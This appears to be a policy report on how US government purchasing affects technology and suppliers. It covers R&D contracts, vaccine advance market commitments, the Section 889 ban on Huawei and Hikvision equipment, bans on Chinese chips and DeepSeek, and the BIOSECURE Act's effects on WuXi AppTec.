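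Slavtchev and Wiederhold (2016), in *Does the Technological Content of Government Demand Matter for Private R&D?*, studied ordinary purchases, excluding research contracts. They compared US states from 1999 to 2009 by the share of federal procurement in each state that went to high-tech industries. When that share rose by 10 per cent, private R&D in the state rose by about 0.8 per cent. This means each dollar the government moved from low-tech to high-tech purchases added 21 cents of private R&D.

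Agencies may buy more high-tech goods in states where research is already growing, so Slavtchev and Wiederhold also used the membership of the Senate Appropriations Committee, which helps decide where federal money goes. A senator who joins it tends to win visible projects for the state, such as roads and public buildings, which changes the mix of federal spending there for reasons unrelated to the state's industries. The result was similar in this test. The test is open to some doubt because the same senator might also win money for university laboratories, which could affect private R&D directly. Slavtchev and Wiederhold did check whether universities and research subsidies explained their main result, and found that they did not. State figures also make it hard to tell how much of the research was new and how much had moved from another state.

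Older studies cited by Belenzon and Cioaca disagree about whether government funding crowds out private R&D. Wallsten found in 2000 that small-business research awards displaced companies' own R&D spending. Lichtenberg studied 169 contractors from 1979 to 1984 and estimated that each extra dollar of competitive procurement led to 54 cents of additional company R&D. The two studies covered different types of company, with different sales prospects. Research funding seems to increase private R&D spending when it is a credible step towards a large sale, and Wallsten's small companies may have had less reason to expect one.

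Guaranteeing a production contract to the winner of an R&D contract encourages companies to invest in research, but it also removes competition at the production stage, where most of the money is spent. Since the 1990s US policy has moved towards competition and commercial products, notably with the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. Belenzon and Cioaca found that crowding in weakened over the same period. The journal version of their study, *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (2025), uses a smaller set of contracts, worth $4.2 trillion, and still finds that R&D contracts increase corporate research. A related abstract by Belenzon and Cioaca adds a model in which agencies should combine the R&D and production stages for early-stage research by companies that can also manufacture the product.

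### Paying for a vaccine before it exists

Vaccines for poor countries, like the first integrated circuits, start without enough private demand, but for vaccines that demand may never arrive because the people who need them cannot pay much. A company that has already built a factory also has little bargaining power against a buyer who demands a low price. An advance market commitment is meant to solve both problems. Donors promise in advance to pay a set amount for each dose of a vaccine that meets a published standard, and in return the company agrees to keep supplying it cheaply.

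The first large test was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in young children. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion through Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. The target was 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply a share of that amount for ten years could earn the same share of the $1.5 billion. It would receive $3.50 a dose from this money, in addition to a base price of no more than $3.50, until its share ran out.

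GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent of the target. That entitled each of them to 15 per cent of the fund:

0.15 × $1.5 billion = $225 million

$225 million ÷ $3.50 = about 64 million doses

Each company would receive $7 a dose for about the first 64 million of its 300 million doses and at most $3.50 for the rest, an average of at most $4.25 over the ten years. The higher early price let the companies recover the cost of new production capacity sooner, and the cap limited what buyers paid for later doses.

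By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder. How much the donors' commitment contributed to those benefits is disputed. GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished developing their vaccines for rich countries when the donors signed, so the money can hardly have caused them to be invented. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that the donors overpaid two companies that were already making large profits from pneumococcal vaccines elsewhere.

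Kremer, Levin and Snyder reply that the commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccine was mainly useful for getting factories built. They compare it with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi introduced at around the same time without such a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate about five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. This is reasonable evidence that the money sped up delivery, but a comparison of two vaccines cannot rule out other explanations, such as differences in manufacturing problems, and Kremer had promoted the idea for two decades. The main evidence for an effect on research is a third pneumococcal vaccine, which the Serum Institute of India brought out about ten years after the agreement at around $2 a dose.

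### Covid-19 vaccines

In 2020 the US government ordered Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. In July it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Pfizer took no federal money for development, so the contract was close to pure demand-pull. Moderna received up to $955 million for development and then an order worth about $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. Regulators authorised both vaccines that December.

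Under the two contracts, Pfizer would have borne the cost if its vaccine had failed, whereas the government would have lost much of what it had paid Moderna if Moderna's had failed. Pfizer's terms are easier for a large company to accept than for a small one that has never sold a product, as Moderna was then. The government also backed several other vaccines because it could not tell which would succeed. Novavax was promised $1.6 billion in July 2020 but did not get US authorisation until two years later.

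These purchases probably brought forward large-scale production, since companies made doses while their trials were still running. It is less clear that they sped up the invention of the vaccines. Because every rich country wanted to buy a vaccine, Pfizer would very likely have developed its own without the American order. The order mostly affected how many doses were ready on the day of authorisation and who received them.

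### Defence purchases of bio-made products

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to advise it, wants the Pentagon to use the same tools for products made with living cells. Its April 2025 report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, recommended that Congress require the Pentagon to make advance market commitments and offtake agreements for biotechnology products it needs. Companies can engineer microbes to produce chemicals, fuels and materials, but many struggle to pay for moving from the laboratory to a factory. An offtake agreement is a contract to buy a certain amount of a factory's future output, which a company can show to a bank when it applies for a loan.

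The idea that government demand speeds up a new technology fits the evidence best for products that only the military wants, or that it wants much sooner than other buyers do. It fits less well for a chemical that already has a cheap version made from oil. The Pentagon could create a market for the bio-made version by paying extra, but private customers would buy it only if its cost then fell far enough. Private buyers took up integrated circuits because costs fell steeply as production grew, and the costs of a fermentation plant may fall much more slowly.

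The defence act for fiscal 2026 included the BIOSECURE Act, which adopted another of the Commission's recommendations by restricting certain Chinese suppliers. The restrictions may send orders to those suppliers' competitors, but they do not guarantee any competitor a price or quantity. A signed offtake agreement would therefore be much more useful to a bank deciding whether to finance a new American plant.

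### AI already has buyers

Because private money already dominates the general-purpose AI industry, developers would build the technology even without federal orders. They would welcome more orders, but these are unlikely to make the technology arrive much sooner. The Pentagon's chip programme of the 1980s is a closer precedent than Apollo, because the government was then, as it is now in AI, a small customer trying to influence an industry with much larger ones.

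Federal demand could still matter for AI products that private customers do not want or will not pay for. Some are purely military. Others might be safety measures that mostly benefit people other than the buyer, such as better ways to stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. Belenzon and Cioaca's results give some reason to expect companies to respond, since guaranteed demand had its effect on research that was hard to profit from privately. But neither their study nor the others examined AI safety, and an advance commitment would need a standard that a product must meet before the government pays. A regulator can test whether a vaccine prevents disease, but it is much harder to write a test for AI safety that a developer could not pass by training the model for the test.

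Where private companies are already far ahead, a government agency may get more by asking what they could do for it than by writing a detailed specification. Howell and colleagues found that the relative advantage of open competitions was larger for companies outside the defence sector, so this approach may work well with AI companies.

Assured government demand could do more for AI chips in China than in the United States. Chinese state buyers can give domestic manufacturers a market while their chips are still worse than Nvidia's. The US government is a small buyer of chips and has relied on factory subsidies to influence where companies make them.

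## What did the US ban on Huawei and Hikvision equipment achieve?

Section 889 shuts five companies out of federal purchasing: Huawei and ZTE, which make telecommunications equipment; Hikvision and Dahua, which make surveillance cameras; and Hytera, which makes two-way radios. The law has probably reduced federal purchases of their products, although several agencies have broken it. Schools and local governments bought less of the equipment after the law passed but did not stop buying it. An assured government buyer can help a company grow, but losing federal customers does not seem to have weakened these companies much.

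A ban can achieve one of these results without the others. If a Hikvision camera is a security risk, an agency that refuses to buy it is safer even if Hikvision still sells the same camera to schools.

### What the law forbids

Since August 2019, Part A of Section 889 has barred agencies from buying equipment or services that rely on the five companies' products as "a substantial or essential component". For the camera and radio makers, it covers only equipment for public safety, security of government buildings, surveillance of critical infrastructure and other national security purposes. Contractors must pass Part A on to their subcontractors at every tier.

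Part B took effect a year later and bars agencies from contracting with any company that uses the equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. For example, a consultancy cannot take a Navy contract if one of its offices has a network that depends on a Huawei router, even if that office serves only private clients.

Under the FAR Council's interim rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), Part B binds only the company that signs the contract, not its subcontractors. The council said it was considering extending Part B to the contractor's American parents, subsidiaries and affiliates. Under the rule as it stood in July 2020, a large company could apparently keep its Huawei equipment in one subsidiary and bid for federal work through another.

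The law has two exceptions. Agencies may buy services that connect to another company's network, such as roaming, and equipment that can neither redirect users' data nor expose its contents. The council read the first exception narrowly, so it covers a phone company that sells roaming to an agency but not a contractor that uses such a connection for its own business. This creates a problem for contractors with factories in countries where Huawei equipment is hard to avoid, and the council asked companies how they would handle it.

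An agency head could also waive Part B for a contractor, but only once and until August 2022 at the latest. The contractor had to explain why it needed more time, list the banned equipment in its supply chain and submit a plan to remove it. The council expected a waiver to take at least a few weeks and said an agency in a hurry could reasonably choose another bidder. The Director of National Intelligence can grant waivers with no end date.

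### Who checks, and what it costs

Contractors check their own compliance with the ban. Before bidding, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means looking through the information it already has about who made its equipment, but does not require an audit. If it finds nothing, it can state that it does not use the banned equipment, and the official in charge of the contract can generally rely on that statement. If the statement is false, the company is in breach of contract and can lose the work.

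The FAR Council estimated that Part B would cost companies at least $12 billion in its first year and $2.4 billion a year after that. The government would spend another $11 billion at first and then $2.2 billion a year. Nearly all of this was paperwork. The council assumed that 102,792 contractors would each fill in a form 378 times a year, at three hours a form and $94.76 an hour:

3 × $94.76 × 102,792 × 378 = $11.0 billion

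The council assumed that officials would take just as long to review each form. Six weeks later it issued a second interim rule, also called *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020) in the Federal Register, which let companies that do not use the equipment say so once a year instead of repeatedly. The council guessed that a fifth of contractors would be able to skip the repeated forms in the first year, saving them $2.2 billion. It also estimated that an official would need five minutes to review the annual form.

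Neither estimate included the cost of searching for banned equipment or replacing it, because the council had no reliable data on either. For a company with Huawei equipment in several countries, those costs could far exceed the cost of the form. The published totals are therefore a poor guide to what the ban cost, and could be too high or too low.

The council also expected agencies to pay higher prices. Contractors would pass on some of their costs, and some companies would leave the federal market, particularly technology companies with many private customers. The council did not estimate how many would leave. The model of a supplier's decision also predicts that companies will leave if they make only a small share of their sales to the government.

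### Are federal networks safer?

*Banned in D.C.* (Corrigan, Fontanez and Kratsios, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most detailed independent study of the ban. It reports that the Army, the Air Force and the Drug Enforcement Administration all bought banned technology after the law took effect. Some of these purchases reportedly went through GSA Advantage, an online shop whose products the General Services Administration (GSA) is supposed to have vetted. Journalists and people in the industry discovered the violations, which the agencies had not disclosed.

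These cases show that violations occurred, but not how often. Agencies were making about 39 million contract awards a year when the ban began, so a few known violations could be rare mistakes or a small part of a common problem. Because contractors vouch for their own compliance, the system is unlikely to reveal which is true.

Even an honest contractor can miss banned equipment, because the name on a device may not be its manufacturer's. Dahua made cameras for dozens of other companies, which sold them under their own brands. It also owned Lorex, a Canadian brand. A contractor that searched its records for "Dahua" would find none of these cameras.

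The law also let agencies keep using any equipment they had bought before the ban until it wore out. Corrigan and colleagues add that the law is too rigid, since officials can add companies to the ban but only Congress can remove one.

How much safer the ban made federal networks also depends on how dangerous the equipment was. US officials argued that Chinese law could force manufacturers to build in backdoors, which are hidden ways into a device. Security researchers have found weaknesses in Huawei and Hikvision products, but Corrigan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Chinese government ordered them or they were ordinary bugs. According to Light Reading's *Huawei, ZTE continue to sell equipment to US schools, hospitals and others*, the manufacturers deny that their equipment is a risk. Chinese hackers also have easier ways into networks. In early 2021 they broke into many local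 governments through a flaw in Microsoft's email software, and a ban on Chinese hardware would not have prevented this.

There is still a reasonable case for the ban as a precaution. An agency cannot take apart every camera it buys, and for most purposes it can buy a similar one from a company in Canada, Japan or South Korea. The ban probably made federal networks somewhat safer by reducing the number of new devices that a hostile government might be able to exploit. But its advocates cannot point to an attack it stopped, and the public evidence is too limited to show how much banned equipment remains.

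### Did other public buyers follow?

Section 889 bars agencies from funding purchases of the equipment through grants or loans, but it does not stop states, cities and schools from buying it with their own money. To find out how many did, Corrigan and colleagues searched for the five manufacturers' names in the records of GovSpend, a company that tracks government purchases. They then reviewed the results by hand, removed items such as camera mounts and phone cases, and grouped the rest into purchase orders.

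They found 5,680 orders by 1,681 state and local bodies between 2015 and 2021, worth $45.2 million in total.

| Year | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 510 | $2.7m |
| 2016 | 788 | $7.0m |
| 2017 | 956 | $13.5m |
| 2018 | 1,139 | $8.7m |
| 2019 | 1,029 | $5.0m |
| 2020 | 626 | $6.0m |
| 2021 | 632 | $2.2m |

About 71 per cent of the money was spent from 2015 to 2018, before Part A took effect. One university in Michigan spent $15.1 million, a third of the total, on Huawei network equipment and support. The other 1,680 buyers spent an average of about $18,000 each over the seven years, and half of all buyers placed only one order. The $45.2 million total is therefore a poor measure of how far local governments ignored federal warnings.

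The number of orders, a more informative measure, more than doubled between 2015 and 2018, then fell by 45 per cent by 2021. This timing fits the view that the federal ban deterred other public buyers. But the study has no comparison group like the one Simcoe and Toffel used for green buildings, and the pandemic disrupted school and city budgets in the same years. Federal officials were also warning publicly about Huawei, which might have discouraged buyers even without a ban.

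GovSpend misses some purchases because it does not cover every public body and its source documents often leave out details. A search for five names also misses relabelled equipment. After 2018, distributors had more reason to leave a Chinese manufacturer's name off an invoice, so purchases could have fallen less than the data suggest. Agencies that know more about security also tend to publish less about their equipment, which may be one reason schools are so prominent in the data.

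Schools, colleges and universities placed three-quarters of the orders. Price is a likely reason. A basic Hikvision dome camera cost about $90, less than half the price of similar cameras from Canadian, Japanese or South Korean companies, which would appeal to a school district with a tight budget and no security specialist. Corrigan and colleagues argue that even a cheap device matters because a hacker could reach the rest of a network through it. They are right, but a camera at a school is less valuable to a foreign intelligence service than one at an air base, and their study does not weigh the risk of each purchase.

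By October 2022 only five states had restrictions of their own.

| State | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont (2019) | State agencies may not buy from the five companies or Kaspersky, a Russian software firm, and must start removing what they have | No money for replacements |
| Louisiana (2020–21) | State agencies and publicly funded schools may not buy equipment that Section 889 covers | Only as good as the federal list |
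| Texas (2021) | No critical infrastructure contracts with companies linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Distributors can still sell the equipment |
| Georgia (2022) | Companies that the Chinese government owns or operates may not bid | Distributors can still sell the equipment, and the law does not say which companies it means |
| Florida (2022) | State agencies may not buy technology that a federal agency has banned on security grounds | Officials may ban more products on loosely defined evidence |

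The Texas and Georgia laws ban sellers, but they should ban products. A Texas agency could not buy a camera from Hikvision but could buy the same camera from a local shop, and most of the recorded purchases went through distributors. Vermont had no recorded purchases after its directive, but it had none in the four years before it either, so the directive cannot fully explain their absence.

In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a ban on new approvals for equipment it had listed as a security risk. Almost every device that emits a radio signal needs FCC approval before anyone can sell it in the United States, so the ban went further than any purchasing rule by affecting private buyers as well as public ones. It also makes it hard to attribute any later fall in sales to Section 889.

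### Paying to remove old equipment

Many small American phone companies had built their networks with Huawei and ZTE equipment because it was cheap. The Rural Wireless Association told the FCC that Section 889 would affect at least a quarter of its member carriers. A separate 2020 law barred carriers from spending FCC subsidies on such equipment and set up a programme to pay smaller carriers to replace the equipment they already had.

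Congress gave the replacement programme $1.9 billion, but the first applicants asked for $5.6 billion. The FCC approved about $5 billion of these costs but could at first pay only about 40 per cent of each claim. Some carriers could not afford to finish the work and asked for more time, so equipment that the government considered a threat to national security stayed in use. Congress did not provide the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024, four years after the original money.

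The programme covers only Huawei and ZTE equipment. Corrigan and colleagues note that adding the other banned manufacturers would raise the cost considerably. They also doubt that replacing everything makes sense, because equipment at a power station needs more protection than equipment on a university lawn, and the replacements will have bugs too.

### Did the ban weaken the companies?

Direct sales to American governments were too small to matter much to Huawei. It was the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment and had revenue of more than $100 billion in 2018, the year Congress passed the ban. All the state and local purchases in the CSET study, which covered seven years, add up to less than 0.05% of that year's revenue.

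Part B could have cost the Chinese companies more, because it also gave every federal contractor a reason to avoid their products in its private business. About 100,000 firms win federal contracts in a typical year, and some are large multinationals. But nobody knows how much Chinese equipment these contractors would otherwise have bought.

Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, after US export controls had cut it off from advanced chips and it had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand. Either would have hurt it far more than losing federal contractors as customers. Hikvision's annual revenue rose by more than 60 per cent in three years, from about 50 billion yuan in 2018 to about 81 billion in 2021. It evidently found other customers, though it might have grown faster without the ban.

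### The ban on Chinese chips

Congress took a similar approach to semiconductors in Section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal 2023, which names three Chinese chipmakers, SMIC, YMTC and CXMT (*FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products and Services*, by the law firm Wiley). From 23 December 2027, agencies may not buy electronic products or services that contain these companies' chips. For critical systems, agencies also may not buy a product that uses another product containing such a chip, such as the control station for a drone that has one.

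Congress named the companies in the law, so the ban does not depend on the Pentagon's view of them. In February 2026 the Pentagon issued an update to its 1260H list that left out YMTC and CXMT, then withdrew it within hours, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The ban would have remained in force under either version of the list.

The FAR Council proposed detailed terms that month in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), published in the Federal Register, and took comments until 20 April. The proposal covers what a company supplies to the government and has no equivalent of Part B, so a contractor could keep a computer with a CXMT memory chip in its own office. Contractors would still have to impose the terms on all their electronics subcontractors.

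Chips are harder to trace than cameras. A power adapter or a phone may contain chips that its manufacturer bought through several intermediaries, and replacing a chip can mean redesigning the product. Congress allowed five years to make these changes, compared with one year for Part A of Section 889 and two for Part B. The council also proposed an extra year for commercial products that have no alternative. Agencies could grant renewable waivers of up to two years if no suitable product were available at a reasonable price and the waiver would not harm national security.

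The proposal gives companies more reason to look for banned chips. A contractor that finds one in a product someone else made, and reports it in time, faces no civil liability for the discovery. If the contractor made the product itself, it must also make a serious, documented effort to remove the chip. Reports are due within 72 hours, although the statute allows up to 60 days.

Section 5949 could also affect private buyers more directly than Section 889 does. Certain contractors would have to tell their private customers when a product contains a banned chip. Some might then ask for a product without one, but others might not care, especially if the product with the chip is cheaper.

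The council estimates the total cost at about $1.86 billion over ten years, much less than its first estimate for a single year of Part B. It expects most companies to review their whole product range at once instead of starting again for each bid. Its earlier estimate changed a great deal when it changed one form, so this one may also be unreliable.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models

The US then targeted Chinese AI models. Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Pentagon 30 days to order the removal from its systems of any AI made by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer. The ban also covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. *AI supply chain and security*,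 by the law firm Freshfields, presents the ban as a continuation of Section 889.

It differs from Section 889 in two ways. First, the Pentagon must remove any banned AI it already has, which is much easier with software than with cameras or phone masts. Second, according to the summary in ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*, from a CSET project that tracks AI laws, the ban on contractors applies to their work for the Pentagon. A contractor that uses DeepSeek only for private clients would not break it. The Pentagon can also grant waivers case by case, including for scientific research.

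A separate provision of the same act, Section 6604, bans DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write the first standards, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. Neither provision covers the civilian agencies. In 2025, members of Congress introduced bills to keep DeepSeek off all federal devices and to restrict other Chinese AI across the government. Drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence act also address AI purchasing and US adversaries' AI capabilities, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The states acted faster on DeepSeek than they had on Huawei. Texas, New York and Virginia all barred it from state government devices within a few weeks of its becoming widely known in January 2025.

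The bans on DeepSeek make most sense as a way to protect government data. When an official types a question into DeepSeek's own app, the company receives it in China. The bans are unlikely to weaken DeepSeek much, because it gives its models away for anyone to download and had little American government revenue to lose.

Free downloads also make the ban harder to enforce. A software company can run a DeepSeek model on its own American servers, train it further and sell the result under a new name. This keeps the user's data out of China, but the model may still have flaws or biases from its original training. An inspector can open a relabelled camera and look for Dahua's parts, but an agency will often have to rely on the seller to find out where an AI model came from.

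## How does the BIOSECURE Act work, and has it moved the biotechnology industry?

The BIOSECURE Act applies the approach of Section 889 to biotechnology, but it restricts less of a contractor's business and gives companies longer to prepare. Its bans will probably start in the second half of 2028, but some American drug companies stopped working with WuXi AppTec within weeks of the Pentagon adding it to the 1260H list in June 2026. The losses WuXi has documented seem small next to its American sales. The law has clearly made some customers more cautious, but there is little evidence so far that customers are leaving Chinese suppliers in large numbers.

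### How a company gets onto the list

The 2024 bill listed five companies: the sequencing firms BGI, MGI and Complete Genomics, and two contract development and manufacturing organisations (CDMOs), WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics. It failed partly because of concerns about due process, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The law President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 instead has the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) compile the list, and OMB can add a company in two ways, according to the law firm Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

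First, OMB can list as a biotechnology company of concern any company on the Pentagon's 1260H list that has some involvement in biotechnology equipment or services. An earlier Senate version of the act did not require that involvement, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. It would have covered every company on the Pentagon's list, which by June 2026 included the carmaker BYD.

OMB can also designate a company itself if the company meets three criteria:

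- It is under the direction or control of a foreign adversary's government, or acts for it.
- It has some involvement in biotechnology equipment or services.
- It poses a national security risk, for example because it works with that country's military, gives genetic data to its government or collects such data without consent.

The law firm Latham & Watkins lists these criteria in its summary, *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law, Limiting Grants With “Biotechnology Companies of Concern”* (2025). A federal court later wrote that a company must be on the 1260H list to qualify, but the court discussed only the first route, and its decision did not depend on that statement.

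A company that OMB designates under the three criteria gets a notice with the reasons, except any that are secret, and has 90 days to object. The notice may suggest changes that would get the company off the list. OMB cannot make the designation public until it has considered the company's reply. A company covered because it is on the Pentagon's list has no such chance to object under the Act and has to challenge the Pentagon instead.

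OMB had apparently not published its first list by early December 2026. To include companies under the three criteria by the 18 December deadline and give them the full 90 days, it would have had to notify them by about 19 September. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did, because the process is confidential.

The Pentagon's June 2026 update added three biotechnology companies: WuXi AppTec, Complete Genomics and Novogene, which sequences DNA for customers. The table shows the main companies' status in early December.

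| Company | Named in the 2024 bill? | On the 1260H list? | Five-year protection for existing contracts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGI | Yes | Yes, since before the Act | No |
| MGI | Yes | Yes, since before the Act | No |
| Complete Genomics | Yes | Since June 2026 | Yes |
| Novogene | No | Since June 2026 | Yes |
| WuXi AppTec | Yes | Added in June 2026, removed in November | Yes, if OMB lists it |
| WuXi Biologics | Yes | No | Yes, if OMB lists it |

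### What the Act forbids

Once the bans start, agencies cannot buy biotechnology equipment or services from a listed company, and contractors and grantees cannot use that company's equipment or services in federally funded work. The definition of biotechnology equipment and services is broad and includes sequencing machines, drug manufacturing, software, data storage and consulting.

Suppose a drug developer uses a listed manufacturer for both an antiviral developed under a federal contract and a cancer drug funded by private investors. Under the BIOSECURE Act, the developer must find a new manufacturer for the antiviral but can keep the current one for the cancer drug. Under a rule like Part B of Section 889, it would have to stop using the manufacturer altogether or give up the federal contract.

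The *BIOSECURE Act of 2025*, a Senate bill introduced a week before the final Act was signed, has the same structure as that Act and shows how some of the details work. The bill would have let contractors keep using a listed company's equipment if they had acquired it before the ban began. It also covered some of the Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements, so the Pentagon could not avoid the ban simply by buying outside the FAR.

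An agency head can waive the bans for up to 365 days with OMB's approval, and can extend the waiver once for another 180 days. The Act also has exceptions for intelligence work, health care for federal staff overseas and genetic data that is already publicly or commercially available. Agencies can buy medical products from any company to respond to a declared public health emergency, but this exception does not cover drugs that the government buys in advance to prepare for a pandemic.

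Medicare and Medicaid needed special treatment because of an older law. Since 1992, drug companies have had to offer certain drugs to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) through a supply contract. A company without that contract cannot be paid for its drugs under Medicaid or Medicare Part B, which covers drugs that doctors administer. The BIOSECURE Act could stop a company from signing the VA contract if a listed manufacturer made its drug, and the company would then also lose its far larger sales under Medicare and Medicaid. Drug companies had worried about this under the earlier bill, according to Fierce Pharma's *Biosecure Act heads to Trump's desk with defense spending bill*.

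Congress solved the problem by treating such a company as though it had the VA contract, provided that it offered to sign one and only the BIOSECURE Act prevented it. The company still cannot sell the drug to the VA unless it gets a waiver or an exception applies. A veterans' hospital could therefore be unable to buy a drug that Medicare still pays for at a private hospital.

### When do the bans start?

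The Act gives each agency a deadline that runs from the previous agency's work. If OMB publishes the list on the last permitted day and every later step takes the full time allowed, the dates are as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2026 | OMB publishes the first list |
| 16 June 2027 | OMB issues guidance, 180 days later |
| 16 June 2028 | The FAR Council changes the FAR, a year after the guidance |
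| 15 August 2028 | Bans start for companies listed through the Pentagon, 60 days after the FAR change |
| 14 September 2028 | Bans start for companies that OMB designated, 90 days after the FAR change |
| 16 June 2033 | Protection for existing contracts ends, five years after the FAR change |

Agencies could finish early or miss their deadlines. Lawyers also disagree about companies that were added to the 1260H list after the Act became law, such as Novogene. Latham & Watkins puts them in the 90-day group, but Greenberg Traurig puts them in the 60-day group, where they also fall under the Senate text. The difference is only a month.

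The five-year protection matters much more. It covers contracts signed before the bans start, including any options to extend them, so a drug company could sign a long contract with WuXi AppTec in 2027 and use it for federally funded work until 2033. Congress denied this protection to companies that were already on the 1260H list when the Act became law. Laboratories that use BGI or MGI equipment in federally funded work therefore have about five fewer years to adjust than drug companies that use WuXi.

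The protection for old contracts may also exclude some buyers. The Senate text applies it to contractors that use a listed supplier, but not to an agency's own purchases or to a university that pays the supplier directly from a grant. Greenberg Traurig describes it more broadly, as letting agencies keep buying under old contracts. OMB may have to settle the question in its guidance.

### Why a court rejected the Pentagon's case against WuXi

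The 1260H list began in 2021 as a way to publicise Chinese companies' military ties, and Congress has since attached penalties to it. The Pentagon can list a company that operates in the United States if the Chinese military, security services or certain state bodies own or control it, or if it is "affiliated with" them. Congress added the affiliation criterion in December 2024 and defined affiliation as a close association, formal or informal. The Pentagon must publish a reason for each listing.

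The one-sentence reason given for listing WuXi AppTec was that a Chinese state body indirectly owned the company and that the company was indirectly affiliated with another state body and with the Chinese military. WuXi sued three days after the listing and saw the internal report behind it during the case. On 7 August 2026, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the listing in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that examines the evidence in detail.

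The Pentagon had said that a state-owned aviation company held 5.32 per cent of WuXi through an investment fund, but that figure was the share of the fund made up of WuXi stock. WuXi calculated that a 5.32 per cent stake in the company would have been worth about $850 million in 2019, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. The fund's actual holding was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001 per cent of the company.

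The report also said that WuXi had carried out drug studies with five universities supervised by a Chinese defence agency. It relied on a list of government approvals in which most applicants were international drug companies and WuXi appeared only as an outside laboratory. The University of Michigan had applied for one study, at a hospital attached to one of the five universities, and Boasberg pointed out that the Pentagon's reasoning would make Michigan a Chinese military company too. The evidence of a link to the Chinese military itself was a study at a military hospital. The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk had applied for that study, and WuXi was again a laboratory.

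Boasberg ruled that the Pentagon had misread its own evidence, but did not decide that WuXi was safe. The Pentagon offered no classified material to fill the gaps in that evidence. In November it removed WuXi from its military company list "without prejudice", meaning it could list the company again, according to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

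### Did customers leave before the bans?

WuXi AppTec told the court how some customers and suppliers had reacted to the June listing. One American drug company paused all its dealings with WuXi and another put its joint projects on hold. Two ended or moved projects to keep or obtain government funding. A long-standing customer stopped using WuXi under a new company-wide policy. One supplier suspended shipments, and an online marketplace for research services made WuXi's services hard to buy.

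The Pentagon argued that most of the harm was hypothetical because OMB had not listed WuXi and might never do so. Boasberg replied that customers were already leaving, whatever OMB did later. He also thought they were acting sensibly. A company that expects to lose a supplier in two years has good reason to start its next project with another one, and law firms were advising customers to do so.

WuXi supplied these examples and had to show serious harm to win its case, so the customers may not be typical. The court said only that the losses ran to "millions of dollars" in annual revenue. WuXi has more than 1,000 American customers, which provided about 70 per cent of its revenue in 2025, compared with 15 per cent from China and 11 per cent from Europe. If the annual revenue of $6.7 billion cited in the case is for the same year, American sales were about $4.7 billion. Even $50 million a year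 in lost contracts would be about 1 per cent of that. However, the court expected the losses to grow, because the evidence covered only the first weeks.

The 2025 figure suggests that nearly two years of debate in Congress had not driven away large numbers of American customers. The industry survey of May 2024 found that ties to Chinese manufacturers were widespread, but it cannot show whether companies have since become less willing to use them. Without a later survey of the same companies, the best evidence on willingness is the behaviour of WuXi's customers in 2026.

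Analysts took a different view from the customers in the court case. In June 2026 they expected the growing cooperation between international and Chinese drug companies to continue because of the Chinese companies' cost advantages (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese pharmaceutical firms’ cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist*, South China Morning Post). Both views could be right, because an American company can drop WuXi for a federally funded project and still buy the rights to a new Chinese drug. It can also move the project to a Chinese CDMO that is not on the list.

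Share prices give some idea of how much investors thought the Pentagon's label was harming WuXi. The Chinese business news service Yicai reported in *WuXi AppTec Rises After Judge Blocks US* (2026) that the company's shares rose after the August ruling. They were up about 6 per cent in Hong Kong on the day in November when the company announced its removal. Investors had by then had three months to anticipate the removal, so this rise probably understates the damage the label was doing.

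It is hard to say how much of the reaction was due to the BIOSECURE Act. The 1260H list has its own penalties, including the Pentagon's supply chain ban that starts in June 2027, more than a year before the BIOSECURE bans. The label "Chinese military company" also deters some customers regardless of the law. But the customers that mentioned government funding were responding to the kind of risk the Act creates.

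WuXi has meanwhile continued to invest in the United States, spending about $600 million on a factory in Middletown, Delaware, that was close to opening in late November (Owens, 2026, *Middletown pharma plant co. removed from Pentagon blacklist*). If OMB lists WuXi, drugs made at the factory will be as hard to use in a federal contract as drugs made in Shanghai, because the Act's bans depend on which company provides a service, not where it does the work.

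### How long does it take to switch?

Greenberg Traurig estimates that moving production of a biologic, a drug made with living cells, to another manufacturer takes 12 to 24 months. A company that started when OMB published its list in December 2026 would finish between December 2027 and December 2028. The slowest transfers would finish a few months after the bans start, but most existing contracts with WuXi would be protected until 2033. A waiver lasts at most 545 days, or about 18 months, long enough for a quick transfer but not a slow one.

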